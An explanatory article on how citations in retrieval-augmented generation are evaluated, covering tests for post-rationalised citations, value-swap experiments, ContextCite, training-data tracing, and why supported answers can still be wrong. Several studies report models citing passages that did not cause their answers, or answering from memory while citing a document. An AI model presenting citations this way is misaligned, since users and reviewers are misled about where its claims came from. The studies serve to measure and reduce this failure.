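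The cause determines which fix is worth trying. A better search step helps when the right page is missing, and a clearer table helps when the model reads the wrong row. A stricter prompt may reduce how often the model overrides the documents. If the documents don't contain the answer, none of these fixes will produce a supported figure, and the model needs to decline.

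## Whether the model used the source that supports its claim

Comparing a claim with a source doesn't show where the model got the claim, as with the "Berlin" answer. Where it came from can matter once a document changes. Suppose the manufacturer lowers the torque for stainless housings from 60 Nm to 52 Nm and reissues the pump manual. A model that reads the page will answer 52 Nm, but one that recalls the old figure may keep giving 60 Nm and citing the same page.

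### Support without cause, and cause without support

Worledge and colleagues illustrate the difference between corroborative attribution (support) and contributive attribution (cause) with a model that is asked "What is the diameter of the moon?" and answers 3,475 kilometres. A page with this figure supports the answer whichever model wrote it. A training document contributed to a particular model's answer if that model, trained without the document, would have answered differently. They suggest judging by meaning whether two answers differ, so "At least 3,000 kilometers" would count as different, but 3,475,000 metres would not, because it is the same distance.

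Their definition of contribution covers only training documents. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to the text a model receives along with the question, such as retrieved passages.

The pump manual can support an answer without causing it, as when the model recalls 60 Nm from memory and then cites the right page. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a user asks about titanium housings, which the manual never mentions, and the model treats titanium like stainless steel and answers 60 Nm. The manual's sentence about stainless housings doesn't support that answer, but it did cause it, since without that sentence the model would probably have answered 85 Nm.

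An ordinary support check should catch the titanium error, but it can't catch the recalled figure, because the page supports that figure. Researchers look for such cases by changing the documents and checking how the answer or citation changes.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model chooses its citations by matching words. They used questions from Natural Questions and Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG.

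1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The tester copies a cited statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, and adds it to the end of another passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The tester checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for that statement.

The statement copied into a passage might be just "Emperor penguin". Those words alone give a reader no reason to trust the passage, so Wallat and colleagues treated a citation to it as a sign of post-rationalisation.

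| Passage that received the words | Cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's often-quoted figure of "up to 57%" comes from the second row. The test covered only questions with a suitable uncited document, and the percentages count only the new answers that repeated the original statement (63% to 70% of new answers), so the figure is not the share of all the model's citations that are unfaithful. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one statement, so it may sometimes have added the altered document and kept its original citation.

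### A reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on four 7-billion-parameter models and four question sets. They allowed only one citation per sentence, so a model could not keep the old citation and add a new one. They also always copied the four consecutive words with the most letters.

In one case, the base model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of this answer to the plot summary of an episode of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still in its input.

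Their main improvement was a control run on the same passages without the planted words. The effect of planting is the citation rate with the planted words minus the rate without them. How much the control mattered varied widely across the three variants.

- **Retrieved but uncited passage.** Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model always gives the same output for the same input. The control rate is therefore zero, so the whole measured rate is an effect of planting.
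- **Passage from another question.** Models cited the foreign passage without planted words in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so the control changed little.
- **Passage already cited for another sentence.** The base model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases, which looks alarming. But the control rate was 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan had picked passages that the answer already cited. Planting the words had actually made a citation less likely.

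The 79% to 90% figure was therefore an artefact of how they chose the passages. When they counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, the effect in this variant was 11 to 20 percentage points.

The table shows the rates for the first variant, the main measure. The base model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The other three models are search agents that other teams trained from it with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers.

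| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The rates are much lower than 57%, but the two studies differ in their models, the length of the copied text and the scoring, so they don't show that newer or smaller models more often cite the sources they used. The questions also affect the rate, and every model had its lowest rate on RAGTruth, which uses web pages instead of Wikipedia.

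Reinforcement learning brought no detectable improvement, which is unsurprising because none of the rewards depended on whether the model cited the passage it had used. The only statistically significant change was a worsening on RAGTruth, where R-Search's rate was 3.0 points higher than the base model's. That difference was smaller and not statistically significant when the planted words went into a passage from another question.

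The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more. On Natural Questions, an agent would have had to halve the base model's rate to improve by that much. The study could easily have missed a smaller but still worthwhile drop, such as from 14% to 11%.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the agents had extra training on search tasks that the base model lacked. Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages so that differences in searching would not affect the results. But the agents had learned to search for themselves over several rounds, and they may cite differently when they can search.

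### What a moved citation means

When a citation moves, the model is choosing citations at least partly by matching words, but its first citation may still have been faithful. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article in the first run and cited the article for that reason, then chosen badly in the second run, where the input was different.

Khan and Bhuyan mention another innocent explanation. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the numbered passages, and the cartoon summary contained the words of the answer after planting, so citing it could count as following the instruction. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. The planted words also always came at the end of a passage, and models may give more weight to text in that position. The paper's summary that "roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful" on Wikipedia-based questions therefore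 goes further than the evidence, which shows only that about one in seven moved.

The test can also miss unfaithful citations. A model might answer from memory and then cite the passage that best supports its answer. It would keep citing the Ledger article, because four words in a cartoon summary are poor support, and it would pass the test even though no passage had caused its answer.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other and measured how much more or less likely the model became to open a citation bracket. This technique is called activation patching.

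One question asked for the capital of Uganda. Its wording was the same in both runs, but swapping the model's internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Apparently, the model detects when a name occurs in both the document and the question, and this makes a citation more likely. The internal values at the answer were not among the strongest influences, as one would expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it.

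A model's citations can also change while its answer stays the same. When van Dort and Heuss multiplied the output of the components involved in citing by 1.2, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on whether its answers were correct. They suggest that citing may run in parallel with answering, but they did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. They also studied only one model, mostly with a single short document.

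### Changing the value in the documents

A more direct test is to change the fact in the source, as with the pump page altered from 60 to 52. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this on a large scale. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that repeated the old number had relied on parametric knowledge instead of the documents.

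The table shows the results for the four larger models they tested, with 800 questions each.

| Model | Kept the old value | Answers with the old value that had a citation | Answers with the new value that had a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Models that answered from memory cited a passage about as often as those that followed the documents, so a reader can't tell from a citation which happened. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, kept the old value from memory only 1.2% of the time, possibly because it had learned fewer of the facts.

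The rates depend on how far the new value is from the old one. With dates shifted by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B kept the old value in 4.6% of cases. With shifts of 18 to 40 years, as in the table, the rate was 8.2%, and with shifts of 120 years or more it was 16.3%. The largest shifts probably made some dates hard to believe, as changing 60 Nm to 6,000 Nm would for a torque value.

Incomplete editing can also inflate the result. In their first attempt, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages' text but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then give the year as 2029, and a model that answered 2016 might have read it in the title. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. Someone running the test on a manual would need to change the torque value in every table, heading and diagram that contains it.

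About a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's answers (140) gave both the altered value and the old value from the model's memory, with a note that the source seemed wrong. The test had not allowed for such answers, and the table counts them as following the documents. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate of keeping the old value from 13.3% to 20%.

#### Why support checks miss it

Abbas and colleagues also used entailment models to try to identify the memory-based answers, but the models did no better than chance. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the main checker gave the memory-based claims a higher average support score than the other claims.

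They attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the edit had removed the old value from the passages. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 memory-based claims cited a passage that contained the claimed value. A checker that compared numbers reliably would have rejected them, so this failure has more to do with entailment models' weakness on small details.

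With an unaltered manual, the explanation does hold, because the page really does give the recalled 60 Nm.

### Removing passages and measuring the effect

Changing a value works only when there is a clear value to change, and only about a fifth of the long explanations and lists that Abbas and colleagues tried had a usable number. ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, works for any statement. It removes parts of the documents and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write the same statement.

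1. A program splits the documents into sentences.
2. It removes a random selection of them, with each sentence having a 50% chance of staying.
3. The model calculates how probable the original statement is, given the remaining text.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, typically 32 times, and fits a formula that predicts the probability from which sentences are present.

If *p* is the probability of the statement, the formula is:

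ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *v*₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it isn't, and so on for the other sentences. The weight *w*₁ is the first sentence's score, and *b* is the baseline when every sentence is missing. The left-hand side is the log-odds. The method uses log-odds because a sum of weights can take any value, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1.

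Since most statements depend on only a few sentences, the fitting method sets most of the weights to zero. This is why 32 trials can be enough for a long text. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, they were enough to find the two sentences, out of 98, mainly responsible for the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the statement fell. ContextCite did as well as or better than simpler methods, including ones based on attention or on similarity of meaning. Its 32 trials take about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, although they can all run at once.

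Knowing which sentences led to an answer can also help with checking whether they support it. Llama-3-8B was much better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it was given only the highest-scoring sentences again than when it was given all of them. In the titanium example, ContextCite should pick out the sentence about stainless housings, and anyone who reads it will see that it doesn't apply.

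#### What removal can miss

A source sentence can support a statement and still get a low score. If the model can give the torque as 60 Nm without the manual page, removing the page changes its answer little. The low score is right for someone who wants to know what caused the answer, but a user who expects an ordinary citation may take it to mean that the manual doesn't contain the value.

Statements that follow from earlier parts of the answer are also hard to trace to a source. Suppose an answer gives 60 Nm from a manual page and then converts it to 44 lb-ft. "60 Nm" is already in the answer when the model writes the conversion, so removing the manual page may have no effect on the second figure.

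Repeated information can also make the formula inaccurate. Suppose the manual and a service bulletin both give 60 Nm. The answer has a probability of 98% (log-odds of about 4) if either document is present and 12% (about −2) if neither is. An ordinary linear fit gives each document a weight of 3, which implies that removing either one would make the answer much less likely, when it would actually change nothing. Scoring documents by removing them one at a time is no better, because both would score zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend testing the formula's predictions on a few trials left out of the fit.

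Abbas and colleagues checked whether ContextCite could identify the answers that their value test had traced to memory. On Qwen2.5-7B it scored 0.507, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suggest that removing a passage measures how much it adds to the probability of the answer, while replacing its value tests whether the model answers from the passage or from memory.

Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the documents worked better, scoring 0.79 on average across six models. But this comparison mainly shows what the model already knows, and a model can know a fact and still follow the document. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value for 220 of the claims without documents, yet it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. Fewer than half of the claims the method flagged had come from memory, so Abbas and colleagues conclude that the method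 is not accurate enough to use for warnings.

### Tracing a claim to the training data

If a claim came from parametric knowledge, its origin lies somewhere in the training data. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) named the search for that origin fact tracing. To create cases with a known answer, they found facts that a model did not know, trained it on sentences that stated them, and tested whether different methods could find those sentences.

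Some of the methods estimated influence, which is how much training on a sentence changes the model's prediction. The baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that scores shared words without using the model. Each ranking scored 1 if a correct sentence came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. BM25 averaged 0.78, and the best combination of methods that used the model averaged 0.68. But with made-up facts in varied wording, an influence method scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88.

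Real facts are harder for influence methods because the model may already have partly learned them, so one more sentence stating them changes the model little. Real facts also give BM25 an advantage, because the sentences that state them often share words with the question.

#### Influential texts that don't state the fact

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to the whole training collection of an 8-billion-parameter model, about 365 million passages. Its method, TrackStar, calculates how training on a passage would change the model's weights. It then ranks passages by how closely that change matches the one that would make a given answer more likely.

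For each of about 5,400 facts, they retrieved ten passages with each method and checked whether any of the ten stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage among the ten | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
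| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar (estimated influence) | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect of BM25's, although they stated the fact much less often. For the prediction that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, TrackStar's top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For a question about the native language of a Dutch writer, the top passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. Many other influential passages only mentioned the answer or part of a name. Manuals for other pumps could likewise lead a model to answer 85 Nm.

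Some of TrackStar's advantage comes from the test, since TrackStar's ranking and the test's extra training step both measure how a passage would change the finished model. A passage that taught the model a fact early in training may have little effect once the model knows it. The results therefore show which texts would now make the answer more likely, but these may not be the texts that first taught it to the model. Chang and colleagues also found that TrackStar's passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap between influence and support may be smaller in today's much larger models.

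#### Exact matches in trillions of words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach. It searches the full training data of the OLMo models, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, for word-for-word matches with an answer. It finds the longest matches, keeps those with rarer words, and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds, which is fast enough for ordinary users.

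If a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a training document that contains the same words and often find the web page that document came from. But Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat these documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. For example, the phrase "tighten the bolts to 60 Nm" in an answer about one machine could match a manual for a different machine.

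*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, so a phrase it highlights may not occur in full in any training document.

Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on very short pieces, but in longer ones each new name broke the match into fragments that many files shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

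## Why a traceable answer can be wrong

Even when a model takes its answer from the page it cites, the answer can be wrong, as with the manual's 85 Nm for the stainless pump. To get from "the sources support every claim" to "the answer is correct", an evaluator has to assume five more things:

1. The source is true and current.
2. The source applies to the user's product, version and conditions.
3. Each claim keeps the source's qualifiers, such as exceptions and who said what.
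4. The answer combines its claims validly.
5. The claims answer the question and leave out nothing the user needs.

If all five premises hold, the answer's claims and any conclusions drawn from them are true for the user's case, and the user can act on the result. A support check partly tests whether claims keep their qualifiers, but it mostly assumes the other four premises.

If each of the five premises held for 95% of fully traceable answers, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 77%. An answer can still be right when a premise fails, for example when an outdated page gives a value that never changed. If the ratio is below 100%, the torque may be the one unsupported claim.

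### Outdated and conflicting sources

Suppose the pump's manufacturer finds that 60 Nm can damage the gasket on stainless housings and issues a service bulletin that lowers the torque to 52 Nm. The search step retrieves the manual page but misses the bulletin. Answer B still gives 60 Nm and its equivalent in lb-ft. If the grader allows conversions, both claims trace back to the manual and the answer scores 2/2. A mechanic who followed it would still over-torque the bolts by about 15%.

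Lawyers face the same problem when a court overrules an earlier decision. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 legal questions to three commercial research tools that retrieve documents, and graded the answers by hand. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer cited a different case that was real and still valid but described the *Casey* standard. A checker that compared the answer with the cited case could easily have accepted it.

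Technical documents change more often than Supreme Court precedents. Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) compiled 100 questions for *VersionRAG* about 34 technical documents that exist in several versions. An ordinary RAG system answered 58% correctly. GraphRAG, which organises the documents as a network of linked facts, answered 64%. Both retrieve passages similar in meaning to the question without checking which version is valid. The team's own system, which records the order of the versions and the changes between them, answered 90% correctly.

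Much of the problem with outdated sources is therefore fixable. Changes not announced in the documents are harder to detect, and the new system found only 60% of them, compared with 0% to 10% for the other systems. The same team built both the system and the test. The error rates also include all wrong answers, not only those that trace back to an old version.

In regulated work such as aircraft maintenance, the approved manual largely determines which torque technicians should use, even if an engineer could show that another value would work. This removes some doubts about whether the source is correct but makes its date more important, because a superseded page no longer has authority.

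#### When the retrieved documents disagree

If the search had returned both the manual and the bulletin, the model would have had to choose between 60 and 52 Nm. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, tested how models handle such cases. Their benchmark has 736 questions, each with about five documents and one of five labels: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information or misinformation. The label determines what a good response looks like, since a balanced summary suits a real difference of opinion but not misinformation. For 128 of the questions, the documents don't support any answer and the model should refuse to give one.

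Four open models were fine-tuned to assess each document and name the type of conflict before answering. A claim counts as grounded only if a suitable document supports it and the answer cites that document. The table shows results with the shortest prompt (40 words), and its last two columns cover the 487 questions that have a single right conclusion.

| Model | Grounded claims, before | Grounded claims, after | Right conclusion, before | Right conclusion, after |
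|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 84% | 76% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11% | 82% | 77% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 86% | 71% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 79% | 70% | 63% |

With the short prompt, fine-tuning raised grounding by more than 70 percentage points for every model, while the share of right conclusions stayed the same or fell. Much of the rise probably came from the models learning to add citations, because the short prompt didn't explain how to cite. With the longest prompt, Qwen2.5-32B already scored 85% for grounding before fine-tuning. The share of right conclusions rose in seven of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, close to what chance would produce.

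Fine-tuning did make the models much better at refusing when they should. The F1 score for refusals was at most 0.43 before fine-tuning and at least 0.83 afterwards.

The labels describe only the documents the model received. In the pump example, if the search missed the bulletin, the label would be "no conflict" and 60 Nm would count as the right conclusion. A model could score perfectly on this benchmark and still give the mechanic the wrong torque.

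### The right value for a different case

Answer A would be wrong even without the bulletin, because its 85 Nm is current but meant for other housings.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes similar mistakes in medical answers. Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly judged 28 ng/mL of the hormone prolactin to be normal. With retrieval, it called the same level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL that didn't fit the question. Another question asked for the safest single dose of the painkiller Advil. The model answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies had used that as the standard adult dose. The figure was in the sources, but the studies had not tested which dose was safest.

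Magesh and colleagues found this kind of error often enough to name it "inapplicable authority". An answer has this error when it relies on a document that is from the wrong jurisdiction or court, is about the wrong law, or is no longer in force. For example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule by citing a case about deadlines in the tax court.

They count an answer as hallucinated if it is false or if it cites a source that doesn't support it or doesn't apply. This definition is broader than the one used for the traceable-fact ratio. By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three. The table shows what contributed to these hallucinations. The columns add up to more than 100% because an answer can have several causes.

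| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are the graders' best explanations, since the tools are closed products and nobody outside the companies can see exactly which text the model received. The questions were deliberately hard, and about a third concerned overturned cases, new developments or differences between courts. The tests took place between March and May 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to cover older versions of the products. The rates may well be lower now, but a newer model still has to identify which court's rule applies.

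Decontextualising the claims catches many of these errors, as it did with Answer A's torque. A system can also restrict its search to documents that cover the right model and version. But both methods work only if the user states the condition and the document includes its scope. If a mechanic asks for "the housing torque" without knowing that the housing is stainless, an answer of 85 Nm could pass every check. A good answer would give both values and explain when each applies.

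### Lost qualifiers

Answer A's re-check instruction leaves out "of operation", yet it passed under all three sets of rules in the earlier scoring example.

News reporting relies heavily on qualifiers that identify who made a statement. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 300 articles, court documents and academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM five questions, ranging from very broad to very specific, and varied the number of documents provided.

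Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. Based on the average number of errors per faulty response, there were about 36 hallucinations in total.

The models rarely invented names or numbers. They sometimes added unsupported remarks about a document, such as that its author had written it for a general audience. They also sometimes presented an opinion as undisputed fact, such as what a senator said at a hearing about TikTok's dangers. This second kind of error shows that models can lose attributions, but Hagar and colleagues don't report how many responses or hallucinations involved it. One person did all the labeling, and the samples are too small for precise rates.

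The same could happen with an incident report. If the report says "The operator believes that over-tightening damaged the seal", a model might answer that over-tightening damaged the seal. A lenient checker might accept this answer because almost every word of it is in the report. A maintenance team might then stop looking for the real cause.

Legal tools make this mistake too. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool said a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*. In the cited passage, the court was only describing an announcement by the game's developer, the defendant.

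In another case, Ask Practical Law AI left out an exception. It stated that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, a federal court region. The article it cited described a federal ban on possessing guns, but then explained that the Fifth Circuit's appeals court had held the ban unconstitutional. The pump manual also gives a general rule followed by a sentence that changes it.

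A summary can also omit the limits of a scientific finding, such as which patients the study covered. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries written by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models produced broader conclusions than the originals, even when prompted for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

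A strict support check should catch all of these errors, because "24 hours of operation" in a source doesn't entail "24 hours". They get through when the splitter drops a condition, the judge skips part of a claim, or the checker reads one sentence without the next. Better support checks would therefore help more with lost qualifiers than with outdated sources, where the claim matches its source exactly.

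### Correct claims that do not belong together

Suppose the pump manual lists a maximum flow of 20 cubic metres per hour and a maximum pressure of 6 bar. A user asks how much hydraulic power the pump can deliver. The model quotes both values correctly and multiplies them:

20 m³/h × 6 bar = (20 ÷ 3,600) m³/s × 600,000 Pa ≈ 3.3 kW

The formula and the arithmetic are right, but a centrifugal pump can't reach its maximum flow and maximum pressure at once. It delivers the most flow when there is almost no pressure to work against, and it reaches its highest pressure when the outlet is shut and nothing flows. If the pressure fell in a straight line between those two points, the pump could deliver at most about 0.8 kW, at 10 cubic metres per hour and 3 bar, which is a quarter of the power given in the answer.

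The answer makes three claims, about the flow, the pressure and the power. A grader that accepts calculations would probably score it 3/3. A grader that accepts only facts stated in the source would score it 2/3, but would give the same score if the calculation were valid.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found a similar weakness in biographies. A model may combine true facts about two people with the same name into a paragraph that describes neither of them. FActScore and citation recall, which check each fact or sentence separately, overrated such paragraphs. When Chiang and Lee changed FActScore to account for which person each fact was about, the scores of four widely used open models fell by more than 10%. A model answering from a manual that covers several pumps with similar names could mix up their specifications in the same way.

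Changing how facts are connected can also mislead. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) describes MontageLie, a benchmark of deliberately misleading summaries of books and television episodes. Each claim in a summary is correct, but together the claims tell a different story from the original. A maintenance history could mislead in the same way if it described a repair and a leak correctly but wrongly implied that the repair came first and caused the leak.

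A model can also draw an invalid conclusion from a gap in its sources. *A Failure Taxonomy for Source-Grounded Question Answering* cites a case in which the retrieved documents didn't mention any fundraising, so the model concluded that none had taken place. Likewise, the bolts may need threadlocker even though the pump manual doesn't mention it.

Formal methods can help with calculations. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with data from company filings and then passes them to a solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92.

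The multiplication in the pump answer is right, so a solver checking it would find no error. To reject the answer, the solver would need a rule that flow and pressure must come from the same operating point, and someone who understands pumps would have to write that rule. The survey also found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees a claim stays true when it is split into smaller ones, so the original claim still has to be checked as a whole.

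### Answers that leave something out

The Cessna answer that left out the master switch could have been dangerous to follow even if every step it included had been traceable. The omission would show up only in the recall score.

Answers to multi-part questions often have gaps like this. If a user asks how two pumps compare and the search step finds only one manual, the model may describe that pump accurately, cite the manual and leave out the other pump. An answer can also mislead through what it implies. *SoK* notes that readers can infer more from a logically sound claim than the evidence supports. If someone asks whether a pump can handle seawater and the answer is "The housing is stainless steel", most people would take that as a yes. Even if the housing is stainless, the seals might not survive salt water.

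#### Whether the retrieved text is enough

One way to detect such problems is to check, before the model answers, whether the retrieved text covers the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information to give a definite and plausible answer. The test needs no reference answer, so a working system can use it on new questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

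In one dataset of questions that require combining several facts, 55% of the contexts were insufficient. When the context was insufficient, leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly across the datasets, by using what they already knew, reasoning across gaps or guessing.

Retrieval also made the models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. The models gave more correct answers overall, but when the text was insufficient, they tended to answer wrongly instead of declining. For example, if someone asks about a titanium housing and the retrieved text covers only stainless steel ones, a model may give an answer that is fully traceable to the text but describes the wrong housing.

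A sufficient context doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Models sometimes failed to combine facts or do the arithmetic even when the context had all the information. The definition is also meant to include contexts that contain a wrong answer, because a system in use has no way to verify the answer. The old pump manual would still count as sufficient for the stainless torque after the bulletin replaced its value.

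Joren and colleagues used the test to help decide when a model should decline to answer. Using it together with the model's own confidence raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the questions the models answered. Declining whenever the context was insufficient would have discarded many correct answers.

#### Accuracy and omissions in medical answers

The medical study by Kim and colleagues measured both accuracy and omissions. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each model answered every question with and without retrieval, which gave 800 answers. With retrieval, the models received 16 passages from research articles, textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgments about the passages, citations and answers.

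Only 22% of the passages that the search returned supported any of the points a good answer had to include, and for 31% of the questions no passage did. Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. They also gave references that the search had not returned, which made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's. The researchers could not verify 13% of GPT-4o's extra references and 77% of Llama's.

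The experts judged whether each statement in the answers was true. The table groups the statements by what the model cited for them.

| Evidence cited | True statements, GPT-4o | True statements, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant retrieved passage | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Irrelevant retrieved passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| Reference supplied by the model itself | 96.4% | 85.0% |

For GPT-4o, the type of evidence made a difference of about two points at most, so a relevant citation was only a weak sign that a statement was true. For Llama, the difference was eight to nine points, which suggests that citations are more informative when a model has less medical knowledge of its own.

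The comparison has some limits. A passage counted as relevant if it supported any essential point for the question, so a relevant passage didn't necessarily support the statement that cited it. The models also chose what to cite, and they may have had more trouble finding good evidence for difficult statements. Experts agreed only moderately on whether statements were true, with a score of 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

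Omissions were far more common than false statements. The next table shows how many essential points the answers covered, depending on whether the search step found support for a point and whether the model cited that support.

| Essential point | GPT-4o, without retrieval | GPT-4o, with retrieval | Llama, without retrieval | Llama, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support retrieved and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
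| Support retrieved but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| No support retrieved | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

Even when GPT-4o received a supporting passage and cited it, its answers missed 28% of the essential points. Llama missed 43%.

When the search found nothing useful, both models covered fewer points than they had without retrieval, so irrelevant passages may have distracted them. In one case, a patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. Both models gave the length of the illness without retrieval, but the length of the flu season with it. Such an answer could be true and fully supported without helping the patient.

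The answers averaged about 20 statements, so a low error rate per statement still left many answers with at least one mistake. With retrieval, the share of entirely accurate answers fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama.

These results come from two older models and one search method. But when Kim and colleagues filtered out irrelevant passages and used the model's first answer to search again, Llama's score on one medical test rose to 12 points above its score without retrieval. GPT-4o gained 3.4 points on the same test. The study is stronger evidence against trusting whatever a search returns than against retrieval in general.

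### What a better measure could check

Some newer evaluations check more than whether the source supports the answer. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a given text, instructs its judge to mark a step as unfaithful if its conclusion doesn't follow or if it misses critical information that was available. Such a judge could catch an answer that omits an exception on the manual page, but it couldn't account for a bulletin it never received.

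The table shows how far software could go with each premise and what would remain for people.

| Premise | What software could check | What needs an expert or a test |
|---|---|---|
| The source is true and current | Whether the collection has a newer version or a conflicting document | Whether the published value is right |
| The source applies | Whether the stated model, material and version match the document's scope | Which pump the user actually has, and cases the document doesn't cover |
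| The claim keeps its qualifiers | Whether the claim lacks a condition, exception or attribution from the source | Whether a vague qualifier such as "normal use" covers this case |
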